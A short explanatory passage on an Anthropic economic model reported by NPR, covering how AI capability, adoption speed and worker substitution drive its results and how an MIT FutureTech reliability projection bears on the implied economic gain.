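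According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), the model's results depend on how capable and flexible AI is, how quickly firms adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find new work. Reliability isn't listed separately, so someone who expects errors to persist would have to represent them as lower capability or slower adoption. Lower capability limits what AI can ever contribute, while slower adoption mostly delays it.

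Anthropic doesn't predict which scenario is most likely. Its co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that he expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think. MIT FutureTech's projection covers only reliability, with models reaching success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. If firms kept checking all such work and it made up half of the economy, the table implies a gain of at least 56%. That figure depends far more on whether AI reaches half of the economy than on the exact success rate within that range.
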